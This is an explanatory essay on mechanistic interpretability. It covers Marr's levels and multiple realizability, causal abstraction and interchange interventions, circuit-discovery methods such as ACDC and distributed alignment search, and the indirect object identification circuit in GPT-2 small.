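# High-level algorithmic descriptions of neural networks, and whether they depend on the implementation

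## What does it mean to say that a network runs an algorithm?

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose output depends on the input and on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network gives good outputs on many examples, but it produces no description of how the trained network gets from input to output. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that description afterwards. The result is often a short algorithm, a few named steps such as "find the earlier occurrence of this word, then copy the word that came after it".

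Engineers have every weight in the network, so in principle they could write the whole network as one enormous formula. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, argue that such a formula, though complete, would not explain the network's behaviour in any specific context. Collecting more outputs would not explain it either, because very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. A short algorithm would provide an explanation, but researchers find it in one particular network, and it may not describe any others.

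### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The token embedding first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. From then on, each position in the text has its own running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They treat it as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in, while the stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, the unembedding converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

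Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP block (a small network of an older, simpler kind), which then processes each position separately. Their weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text, and they change with every input.

An attention head works in three steps. It first computes a value vector v_i = W_V x_i at every position i, where x_i is the residual stream at that position. It then computes a weighted sum r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j over the current and earlier positions, and finally adds W_O r_i to the stream at position i. The weight A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The head computes it by comparing a "query" vector W_Q x_i with a "key" vector W_K x_j, and a better match gives a larger share. W_Q and W_K therefore determine where information comes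 from, while W_V and W_O determine what gets moved. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are separable.

They also point out that the residual stream has no preferred set of axes, which matters for comparing networks. An engineer could rotate every vector in it and adjust all the matrices that interact with it to match. Almost every weight touching the stream would change, but the network would behave exactly as before.

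### Behaviour, algorithm and implementation

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed understanding any information-processing device at three levels: what it computes and why, what representation and algorithm it uses, and what physical machinery carries them out. For example, different algorithms can sort the same list, and the same algorithm can run on different kinds of hardware.

Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each into its place among those already in order, as card players do with a hand. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half, and then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. If a programmer writes each method once in Python and once in C, the result is four implementations of two algorithms. All four programs have the same behaviour. Given 5, 2, 4, 1, for example, each returns 1, 2, 4, 5.

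The two algorithms differ in their intermediate steps. Insertion sort passes through 2, 5 and then 2, 4, 5. Merge sort produces the two sorted pairs 2, 5 and 1, 4 and combines them. In either language, a merge sort program holds the sorted pair 1, 4 at some point, and an insertion sort program never does. Timing can also distinguish sorting programs, since insertion sort slows down much faster than merge sort as lists get longer. But timing is of little use on a transformer, where every token goes through the same number of layers however hard the problem is. Researchers therefore have to look at the intermediate values, and they have developed causal tests for doing so.

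A neural network's behaviour is the output it gives for each input. An algorithm is a sequence of steps over named intermediate variables that produces the behaviour. The implementation is the particular set of weights, components and activation directions that carries out the algorithm in one network. Marr's bottom level was physical hardware, but the implementation here is still mathematical, and the chips are a level below it. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (Giunti and Garavaglia, 2026) makes the same distinction between the mathematical instantiation of an architecture and its mechanical realization. A description is implementation-specific if it stops being true when the internal parts change but the computation stays the same.

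The levels are less clear-cut than the sorting example suggests, because "the algorithm" depends on how much detail one asks for. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general recipe for training networks. Adam is a more specific version of it, and Adam with a particular learning rate is more specific still. All three can correctly describe the same program.

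The hardware also influences the choice of algorithm. Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, used an earlier scheme of four levels, with an extra level at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms. In their view, the available hardware shapes the mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the mechanisms. Transformers are a clear example.

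### A small algorithm inside a transformer

Suppose a text contains the token A followed by B, and later A comes up again. A reasonable guess for the next token is B. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for instance, the guess is "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a pair of attention heads that makes this guess. As an algorithm it has three steps:

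1. At every position, record which token came just before.
2. At the current position, find an earlier position whose recorded predecessor equals the current token.
3. Predict the token at that earlier position.

A "previous token head" in an earlier layer carries out step 1. At the position of "sat", it adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "cat". The second head, the induction head proper, is in a later layer and carries out the rest. Its query at the final "cat" matches the key at "sat", because the residual stream at "sat" now contains the information added by the first head. The induction head therefore attends to "sat" and copies it forward, which raises the probability of "sat" as the next word.

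A transformer with a single layer cannot do this, because all heads in a layer run in parallel and the second head would take its input before the mark was there. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models without MLP blocks use a cruder method. They adjust the odds for patterns of the form "A … B C", where an earlier A makes C more likely after B, and they have to store a separate adjustment for each combination. The two-head method works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so Olsson and colleagues call it a simple algorithm and contrast it with a memorized table.

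The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour. In practice, the word is used more loosely. In a forum exchange titled *What is a circuit?*, the questioner contrasts this definition with another, in which a circuit is a series of operations on features of the input and the components hardly matter. When asked how crisp circuits are in real networks, the respondent answers, "Generally, not crisp." Both definitions fit the induction example, but the first picks out two heads in one model, while the second describes a procedure (mark the predecessor, match, copy) that many models could share.

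Researchers traced the induction mechanism through the weights of small models without MLP blocks. This is much harder in large models, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head makes B more likely after the second A if B followed the first. Calling a head an induction head therefore does not guarantee that it uses the mechanism found in the small models. Olsson and colleagues also tested the hypothesis that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They studied 34 transformers over the course of training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. They rate the evidence for this hypothesis as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large models.

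They also report heads that match tokens that are similar but not identical, such as the same word in two languages, and so translate a sentence word by word. Whether these heads run the same algorithm depends on whether we write "equals" or "resembles" in step 2.

### Multiple realizability

Philosophers of mind argued about algorithms and implementations long before transformers existed. In the 1950s, some of them held that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, as water is H2O. In *The nature of mental states*, a 1967 essay, Putnam (1975) argued that this would require a single physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The same would have to hold for every other mental state, so a single exception would refute the theory. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that there was an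 exception, perhaps hunger. He conceded that evolution sometimes produces the same structure twice, as with the eyes of octopuses and mammals, which are nearly identical although they evolved from different kinds of cells.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument beyond psychology with the example of money. A law of economics may hold for all monetary exchanges, whether they involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or signing a cheque. A physical description covering all of them would be a long list of alternatives with nothing interesting in common, so the regularity can only be stated in economic terms. Fodor suspected that nervous systems likewise achieve the same psychological end in many different neurological ways.

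Multiple realizability is the thesis that different physical structures can carry out the same function or process. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, treats Marr's levels as maps from detailed states to coarser ones. Identical implementation states must then give identical algorithmic states, but many different implementation states can give the same algorithmic state. On this view, multiple realizability hardly needs an argument, because it follows from what it means to describe something more coarsely.

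It does not follow that any actual systems differ in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* distinguishes realizability, the possibility of different realizers, from realization, their actual existence. The rotation of the residual stream shows that different realizers are possible for transformers. Whether training produces them is an empirical question, and biology gives some reason for caution. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, describes an experiment in which ferrets' optic nerves were redirected to the auditory cortex. The animals could see, which seemed to show that different tissue could support vision. Sceptics replied that they saw much worse than normal ferrets, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. A convincing example needs the same function and relevantly different parts, and both were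 in doubt for the ferrets.

In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) argue that psychologists still need the study of brains and artificial networks, even if the same process can run on many kinds of machinery. They accept that this multiple realizability gives psychology its own subject matter, since its categories do not line up with physical ones.

McGrath and Russin use chess to argue that "not all implementation is 'mere.'" People play chess with carved pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a screen, and no physical property makes something a pawn. A student of strategy can ignore the material, but only because the student already knows the rules. Someone working out the rules by watching would be foolish to ignore that the eight pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, which is a good clue that they move alike. The clue is useful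 where it exists, even though it might be missing with coconuts.

Like the person watching, interpretability researchers do not have the rules, and attention patterns and weight matrices are among their best clues. The argument shows that implementation details can be evidence for discovering an algorithm, but it leaves open whether they belong in the finished explanation. McGrath and Russin acknowledge that other considerations might still favour a purely top-down approach to cognition.

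### Three questions, and why the answers matter

Discussions of whether an algorithm "depends on the implementation" tend to run together three questions that need different evidence.

- Can one algorithm run on different parts? Insertion sort does, in Python and in C. Two transformers might likewise both mark, match and copy, using heads in different layers.
- Can different algorithms perform one task? Insertion sort and merge sort do, and networks with equal scores on a test might differ in the same way.
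- Can one network fit several descriptions at once? Putnam noticed that a single physical system can realize many different automata. Sometimes this is harmless, as with gradient descent and Adam, where one description just fills in the other. It is a problem when the descriptions contradict each other, and a family of "triviality arguments" in philosophy holds that lax standards for implementation let in far too many.

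In practice, it matters whether an explanation of one model also helps researchers understand the next. A report that the sixth head of layer five does the copying is of no use for a model with different heads. Describing it as "a head that matches recorded predecessors" at least gives the next researcher something to look for, though the search will fail if the new model performs the task by another algorithm. And if several incompatible descriptions fit the first model equally well, it is unclear which of them should carry over to the new one.

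In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) warns that because training selects for behaviour and not for circuitry, anyone who studies a single network risks describing accidents of one training run. In one experiment, Schiffman trained three small transformers from different random starting points to predict the same four-state random process. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, but their weights bore almost no resemblance to one another. In each network, a three-dimensional subspace of the activations was enough to do the task. These subspaces lay at 75 to 90 degrees to each other, yet the information in them matched almost perfectly, with correlations near 0.99. A description that named the directions used in one network would therefore have been false of the other two.

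## How is a proposed algorithm tested against a network?

Schiffman's three networks held the same information along different directions, so a fair test cannot require an algorithm to appear in one particular place. Researchers therefore separate the algorithm from the alignment map, which matches each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network's activations. Any test assesses the two together, so a failure may mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the researcher looked for its variables in the wrong place.

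Researchers can arrive at a hypothesis to test in two ways. Working top-down, they guess the algorithm and then search the network for its variables, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". Working bottom-up, they first find the components that matter for a behaviour and then ask what each of them computes.

Both routes depend on changing values inside the network rather than only observing them, because the activations may contain the answer to a sub-question without any later layer using it. If replacing a value changes the output, a later part of the network uses that value.

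### Algorithms as causal models

Hierarchical equality, a task borrowed from psychology, is a standard test case. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, and no otherwise. Two triangles followed by two squares get a yes, and so do a triangle and a square followed by a circle and a star. Two triangles followed by a square and a circle get a no. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, while pigeons have not shown that they can. Some researchers have argued that the task requires a symbolic architecture and that neural networks would not generalize correctly.

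The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues, who gave the gradient descent example, write it as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The inputs A1 to A4 are each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 = A2 and 0 otherwise, B2 is the same for A3 and A4, and the answer C is 1 if B1 = B2.

Written this way, the algorithm also covers hypothetical cases. For example, we can set B2 to 1 regardless of A3 and A4, then compute C. A neural network is also a causal model, with its activations as the variables, so we can intervene on it in the same way.

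In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on a source input, records the value of the chosen variable, and then runs the model on a base input with the recorded value in place of the usual one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) explain in *Causal Abstraction* that the value should come from a real run because an activation produced by an input has a known counterpart, which is the value that the algorithm's variable takes on the same input. An arbitrary number written into a neuron may have no such counterpart.

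For every base and source, the algorithm makes a prediction, which the network either matches or does not. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of matches. If the base and source are always the same input, the intervention changes nothing inside the network and IIA equals ordinary accuracy, so only pairs of different inputs test more than that.

When the match is perfect for every intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The condition is:

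τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level model (the network), H is the high-level model (the algorithm), and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's values. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention, then runs the algorithm with it. Both sides must give the same result for the intermediate variables as well as the answer, whereas IIA compares only answers.

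### A network small enough to check by hand

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues give a small network for hierarchical equality, with weights set by hand. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output Y. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer and applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The weights are:

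```
W1 =  1 -1  0  0      W2 =  1 -1  1  0      W3 =   1
     -1  1  0  0            1 -1  1  0             1
      0  0  1 -1           -1  1  0  1          -0.99
      0  0 -1  1           -1  1  0  1          -0.99
```

Call the neurons of the first hidden layer H1 to H4. The first matrix gives H1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and H2 = ReLU(x2 − x1). Both are 0 if the first two inputs are equal, and otherwise one of them is 1. H3 and H4 do the same for the second pair. So d1 = H1 + H2 is 1 if the first pair differs, and d2 = H3 + H4 is 1 if the second pair differs. Working through the other two matrices gives:

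Y = ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99(d1 + d2))

A Y of 0 means yes, and a positive Y means no. If neither pair differs, Y is 0. If both differ, the expression inside the ReLU is −1.98, so Y is again 0. If only one pair differs, Y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01.

The proposed alignment matches B1 with the neurons H1 and H2, and B2 with H3 and H4. B1 counts as 1 when H1 = H2, and B2 counts as 1 when H3 = H4. One test of B2 uses the base (1, 0, 1, 0) and the source (0, 0, 1, 1).

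1. On the base, both pairs differ. The first hidden layer is (1, 0, 1, 0), Y is 0, and the answer is yes.
2. On the source, neither pair differs, and the first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 0).
3. Now run the base again, but with H3 and H4 from the source. The first hidden layer becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and the second becomes (1, 0, 1, 0). Y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the answer is no.

The algorithm gives the same result. B1 is 0 on the base and B2 is 1 on the source, so they are unequal and C is 0. The correct answer for the base input is yes, so the intervention made the network answer incorrectly, as the algorithm predicted. The network also matches the algorithm under all other interventions on these variables, because Y depends only on d1 and d2, and its value is right for all four possible combinations.

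*Causal Abstraction* includes a larger handmade network for the same task with three shapes. The network has 81 possible inputs. Each intervention runs one input while replacing both intermediate variables with their values from two separately chosen source inputs, so there are 81³, or 531,441, interventions. The accompanying code confirms that the network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

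Three operations turn such a network into the algorithm, and the same paper proves that they are enough for any alignment that assigns separate groups of neurons to separate variables. In the small network, the first operation drops the second hidden layer, which has no counterpart in the algorithm. The second merges H1 with H2, and H3 with H4. The third merges the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into the value "different". This discards which of the two inputs was larger, but nothing later in the network depends on it.

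### Finding the variables in a trained network

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. A variable may be spread over many neurons, and each of those neurons may contribute to other variables too. In that case, copying the activations of a group of neurons from one run to another transfers parts of several variables at once.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a network that computes AND to illustrate the problem. The values of its two hidden neurons are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains a mixture of both inputs. The network answers "true" if the two neurons' values add up to more than 1.8.

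Suppose the algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second input in another. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the first variable's base value with its source value should change the output to "true". But the first neuron is 0.60 on the source and the second is 0.94 on the base. Their sum is 1.54, so the network still outputs "false" and the algorithm appears to fail. However, after the rotation is undone, the first coordinate equals the first input. Replacing that coordinate and reapplying the rotation gives a sum of 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

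Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. The researcher picks a layer and reserves some of the rotated coordinates for each variable. For each base and source, the method rotates the activations, replaces the base's reserved coordinates with the source's, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's prediction. Researchers originally chose the number of coordinates by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, replaced this with a mask learned along with the rotation.

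Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small networks on hierarchical equality, representing each object by a random vector. The networks solved the task perfectly, even for objects not seen in training. In the first hidden layer, DAS reached an IIA of up to 1.00 (chance is about 0.5) for the algorithm with both equality checks. A brute-force search through groups of neurons reached 0.60, and rounding the best rotation to the nearest alignment with whole neurons gave 0.73. By the third layer, no method got above 0.53, presumably because the network had already combined the results of the two checks.

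The same experiment distinguished between algorithms with identical behaviour. One alternative keeps the identity of the first object and does all the computation in the final step, and its IIA was never above 0.55. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the examples used to fit the rotation, so they are better evidence that a good alignment exists than that it holds for new examples.

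High IIA can also leave open what a variable contains. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, an early transformer, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word. For example, if a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car. Negation reverses the relation. An algorithm with one variable for negation and another for the relation between the two words reached an IIA of 1.00 in the ninth layer. But a second rotation split the relation variable almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. Replacing both words also replaces the relation between them, so the first test could not distinguish a variable that stores the relation from one that stores the two words. In the equality networks, the same check did not split the "same or different" variable into object identities.

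A flexible search may also find structure in an untrained network. On small untrained networks, distributed alignment search (DAS) could not raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at all, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. The experimenters took these results as a sign that DAS cannot create behaviour from random structure, though the evidence is mixed at best. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also found that several incompatible explanations can pass such tests at once.

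Restricting the search to rotations limits this freedom, but may miss variables that the network stores in other ways. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's position in the magnitude of a vector instead of its direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that they knew of no similar example in a large pretrained language model.

### Working up from the parts

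The bottom-up route needs only a behaviour to start from. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workflow. Researchers collect prompts that produce the behaviour and choose a way to measure it. They decide how finely to divide the network, for instance into attention heads and MLP blocks. Then they remove as many of these parts as they can without losing the behaviour.

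One example comes from GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. After "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model tends to continue with 18 or higher. The measure is the total probability it gives to numbers above 17, minus the total for 17 and below.

Researchers use activation patching to find the parts responsible. This method needs a second, "corrupted" prompt that has the same form but lacks the relevant information. Here the corrupted prompt has a start year ending in 01, which leaves almost every two-digit continuation possible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes three runs. The clean run uses the original prompt and the corrupted run uses the altered one. In the patched run, one component's activation comes from the other prompt, and the rest of the computation proceeds normally.

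Patching can be done in either direction. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, since the behaviour should weaken if it is. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The results can differ. For example, if two heads supply the same information, corrupting either one may change little, even though restoring either one would be enough.

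Activation patching uses the same operation as an interchange intervention, but the researcher makes a less specific prediction. In the equality example, the researcher could use the algorithm to predict exactly which answer the network should give after the intervention. Activation patching only measures how much the output changes, so it can locate an important attention head without revealing what the head computes. The measurement also depends on which values replace the original activations. Some researchers use zeros or averages, but these can put the network into states that no real input would cause.

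GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections at this level of detail, too many to patch by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the work with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the network as a graph, with an edge wherever one component's output can reach another through the residual stream. Starting at the output and moving backwards, it tests each edge in turn by giving it the value from the corrupted prompt. It removes the edge permanently if

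D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) < τ

Here G is the full network, H is what remains of it so far, and H_new is H without the edge. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The researcher sets the threshold τ (unrelated to the translation τ above), and a higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit.

For the year task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which other researchers had already found by hand, and it recovered all five types of component in their circuit. It was less reliable elsewhere. Conmy and colleagues found that the result could depend heavily on the threshold, the measure and the corrupted prompts, and in one case on the order in which the algorithm tested the edges. ACDC also tends to miss attention heads that make the correct answer less likely. The handmade circuits may also contain mistakes, which would make comparisons with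 them less reliable.

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge. Edge attribution patching takes less compute because it estimates the effects of all edges together from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an activation changes slightly. The estimate can be poor because replacing an activation changes it more than slightly. A refined version uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean values. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, one variant of this version has the best average result on MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

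Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness by running the model with everything outside the circuit set to corrupted values. They then compare the output with the full network's, using either KL divergence or the gap between the scores for the right and wrong answers. A good average score can hide failures on individual inputs, and many published circuits fail strict tests of necessity and sufficiency. The score also depends on whether the test keeps only the selected edges or every edge that leaves a selected component.

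Even a fully faithful circuit shows only how a network's components are connected, and ACDC leaves the researcher to interpret it. An algorithm from the top-down approach is easier to transfer to another network, where researchers can test it with a new alignment map.

### Programs with a known answer

An explanation of a trained network can't be checked against the right answer, because nobody knows it. One solution is to build transformers that run an algorithm chosen in advance.

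*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations roughly correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP variable has one value for each position in the text. Elementwise operations change each value separately, as an MLP block does. The "select" operation compares positions and marks where each one should take its information from, much like an attention pattern. The "aggregate" operation then averages the values at the marked positions, so a position that selects the values 10 and 20 receives 15. Reversing a text takes two lines:

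```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

The first line pairs each position with the one equally far from the other end, and the second copies the token there. The induction algorithm is about as short. It uses one select and aggregate to record each token's predecessor and another to match and copy.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the text "a x b x", it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP block marks each "x" with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks over the current and earlier positions. Another program sorts numbers by counting how many are smaller than each one, rather than by insertion or merging. The count gives each number's place in the sorted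 list, and an attention head moves the number there.

The compiler gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, so the correct alignment map is known from the start. Researchers can therefore tell when a method goes wrong. On two compiled networks, for example, ACDC performed poorly when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted inputs. When Conmy and colleagues used zeros instead, it recovered the correct circuit at every threshold. Zeros may be the worse choice for other networks, but without the known answer, they could not have told which result was correct for these two.

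Test cases of this kind have become more numerous and more realistic. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a collection of 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4, and notes that attention in Tracr's networks is all-or-nothing, whereas a trained head usually spreads its attention. *InterpBench* (2024) uses gradient descent to train 86 transformers to implement known circuits. The training makes interchange interventions have the same effect on a network as on the intended algorithm, and keeps parts outside the circuit from affecting the output. On these networks, ACDC did much better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the components, and about as well as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

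Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from small trained transformers. They first rewrite the network as an equivalent program, with a variable for each path information can take through the layers. This rewriting is exact only if a normalization step in each layer behaves linearly, which they found to be roughly true of many of their networks. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so this first program is unreadable. They then prune it with causal interventions and try to replace the learned matrices with simple operations such as "these two tokens are equal". They accept the shorter program if, on at least 90 percent of inputs, every prediction it makes matches the network's.

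For networks that could handle longer inputs than those in their training data, the procedure often produced a short, readable program. One program found the majority symbol by counting, and another copied text by the induction method. The procedure failed on networks that could not handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that these networks use more entangled mechanisms. That seems likely, although there could still be a short program that requires operations outside their set of simple ones.

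### When an algorithm fits only some inputs

An IIA of 70 percent is hard to interpret because the algorithm might be right for most inputs, or it might be a misleading description that happens to give many correct predictions. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) try to identify which inputs a description fits, and then use different descriptions for different inputs.

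In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look in each layer for the individual numbers, the sums of two numbers (X + Y, Y + Z and X + Z), and the total. Up to the fourth layer, they could find each number separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, X + Y fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because the network can use X when it processes Y, but not yet Z. None of the partial sums fitted perfectly, and the network did not move from one step to the next at the same layer for all inputs.

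A description that mentions only the total is right at every layer but trivial, because it doesn't explain how the network computes the answer. Pîslar and colleagues therefore judge a description by its faithfulness, which is its IIA, and its strength, which is the share of inputs for which it makes a non-trivial claim. A researcher can always raise faithfulness by lowering strength.

A combined causal model divides the inputs into groups and uses a different algorithm for each. For example, a hypothetical network might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once when X is larger. To find the groups, Pîslar and colleagues test each algorithm on every pair of inputs, using each input once as the base and once as the source. For each algorithm, they then collect as many inputs as they can while keeping the average IIA above a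 chosen level. They keep the largest group, remove its inputs, and repeat. Any remaining inputs go to the trivial description.

Their second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". There are 64 possible inputs and two natural algorithms. One evaluates the expression from the inside out, and the other first rewrites it with De Morgan's laws, which turn this example into "X or not Y". In the tenth layer, no single description covered more than half the inputs at an IIA of 100 percent. A combination of two steps from the inside-out algorithm covered 75 percent, and another combination, which included a variable from the De Morgan algorithm, covered 88 percent. At an IIA of 80 percent, combining descriptions had no advantage because each one covered every input by itself.

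These results could come from a network that uses different methods for different inputs, or from one that uses a single method but finishes it in earlier layers for some inputs than for others. The procedure sorts inputs only by whether the interventions succeed, so the inputs in a group may have nothing recognizable in common. A group defined by a simple property, such as X being at most 3, would be stronger evidence of a separate method, because researchers could use it to predict how the network handles untested inputs.

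## Which multi-step algorithms have been found in language models?

The induction algorithm needs two attention heads. Researchers have since found longer algorithms in language models. One of the first, found in GPT-2 small, uses 26 heads.

### Indirect object identification

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose it partly because a short algorithm solves it:

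1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The average gap was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

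Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using a method they call path patching. It replaces what one head sends directly to a later part of the network, while all other heads keep their original outputs. (Ordinary activation patching also picks up effects that travel through other heads.) The replacement values came from the same sentence with three unrelated names, so they contained no information about which name was repeated. The researchers first looked for heads that change the final scores directly, then for heads that change those heads, and so on back to the early layers. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven types:

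| Head type | Heads | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record its place |
| Previous token | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", find that mark and record the same place |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, collect this information and steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
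| Name mover | 3 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" but lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names to the output, mainly after the name movers are gone |

On average, the name movers put 59 percent of their attention on the right name. To see whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the penalty for mistakes during training.

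Step 2 of the algorithm could work in two ways. The S-inhibition heads could pass on the name to avoid ("John") or the place to avoid (the position of the first "John"). To separate the two, the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. In one alteration, Mary and John swapped places in the first clause, so the name to avoid was still John but the place was now Mary's. The gap fell from 3.55 to −0.99, meaning that the model now favoured John. In another, the names were new but the places stayed the same, and the gap fell only to 2.45. Over six such combinations, the result was close to a simple sum:

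gap ≈ 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name

Here "place" is 1 for the original place and −1 for the swapped one. "Name" is 1 for the original name, −1 for the other name and 0 for an unrelated one. The place therefore matters more than twice as much as the name, which the three-step algorithm doesn't specify.

The information about position comes from the duplicate token heads and the induction heads. An induction head normally copies the word that followed an earlier match, but in this circuit it supplies a position instead. The same component can therefore perform different functions in different algorithms.

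### The backup heads and the limits of the circuit

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three known ones at once. To their surprise, the gap shrank by only 5 percent. Other heads now copied the name, and they labelled the eight most influential "backup name movers". Four of these look much like ordinary name movers, while the other four have different attention patterns. The researchers guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

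Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation. They treat removal as one point on a scale λ, where 1 leaves an earlier component's signal as it is, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. For many later components, the contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. If own is 0 and γ is −0.5, the component contributes −0.5 in a normal run, so it works against the answer. When a researcher removes the signal, the contribution rises to 0. The component has only stopped working against the answer, although it seems to be compensating for the removal. A true backup's contribution would stay level until the signal became weak enough, and then rise. On the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention can reach follow a straight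 line with a negative slope. If this account is right, "backup" describes what happens after a removal better than it describes what these heads normally do.

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit, apart from the MLP blocks, with average values. The gap was 0.46 smaller than in the full model, so the circuit kept 87 percent of it. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, differing from the full model by 0.1. So a circuit can match the full model on this measure and still omit parts that do the same work as the parts it includes.

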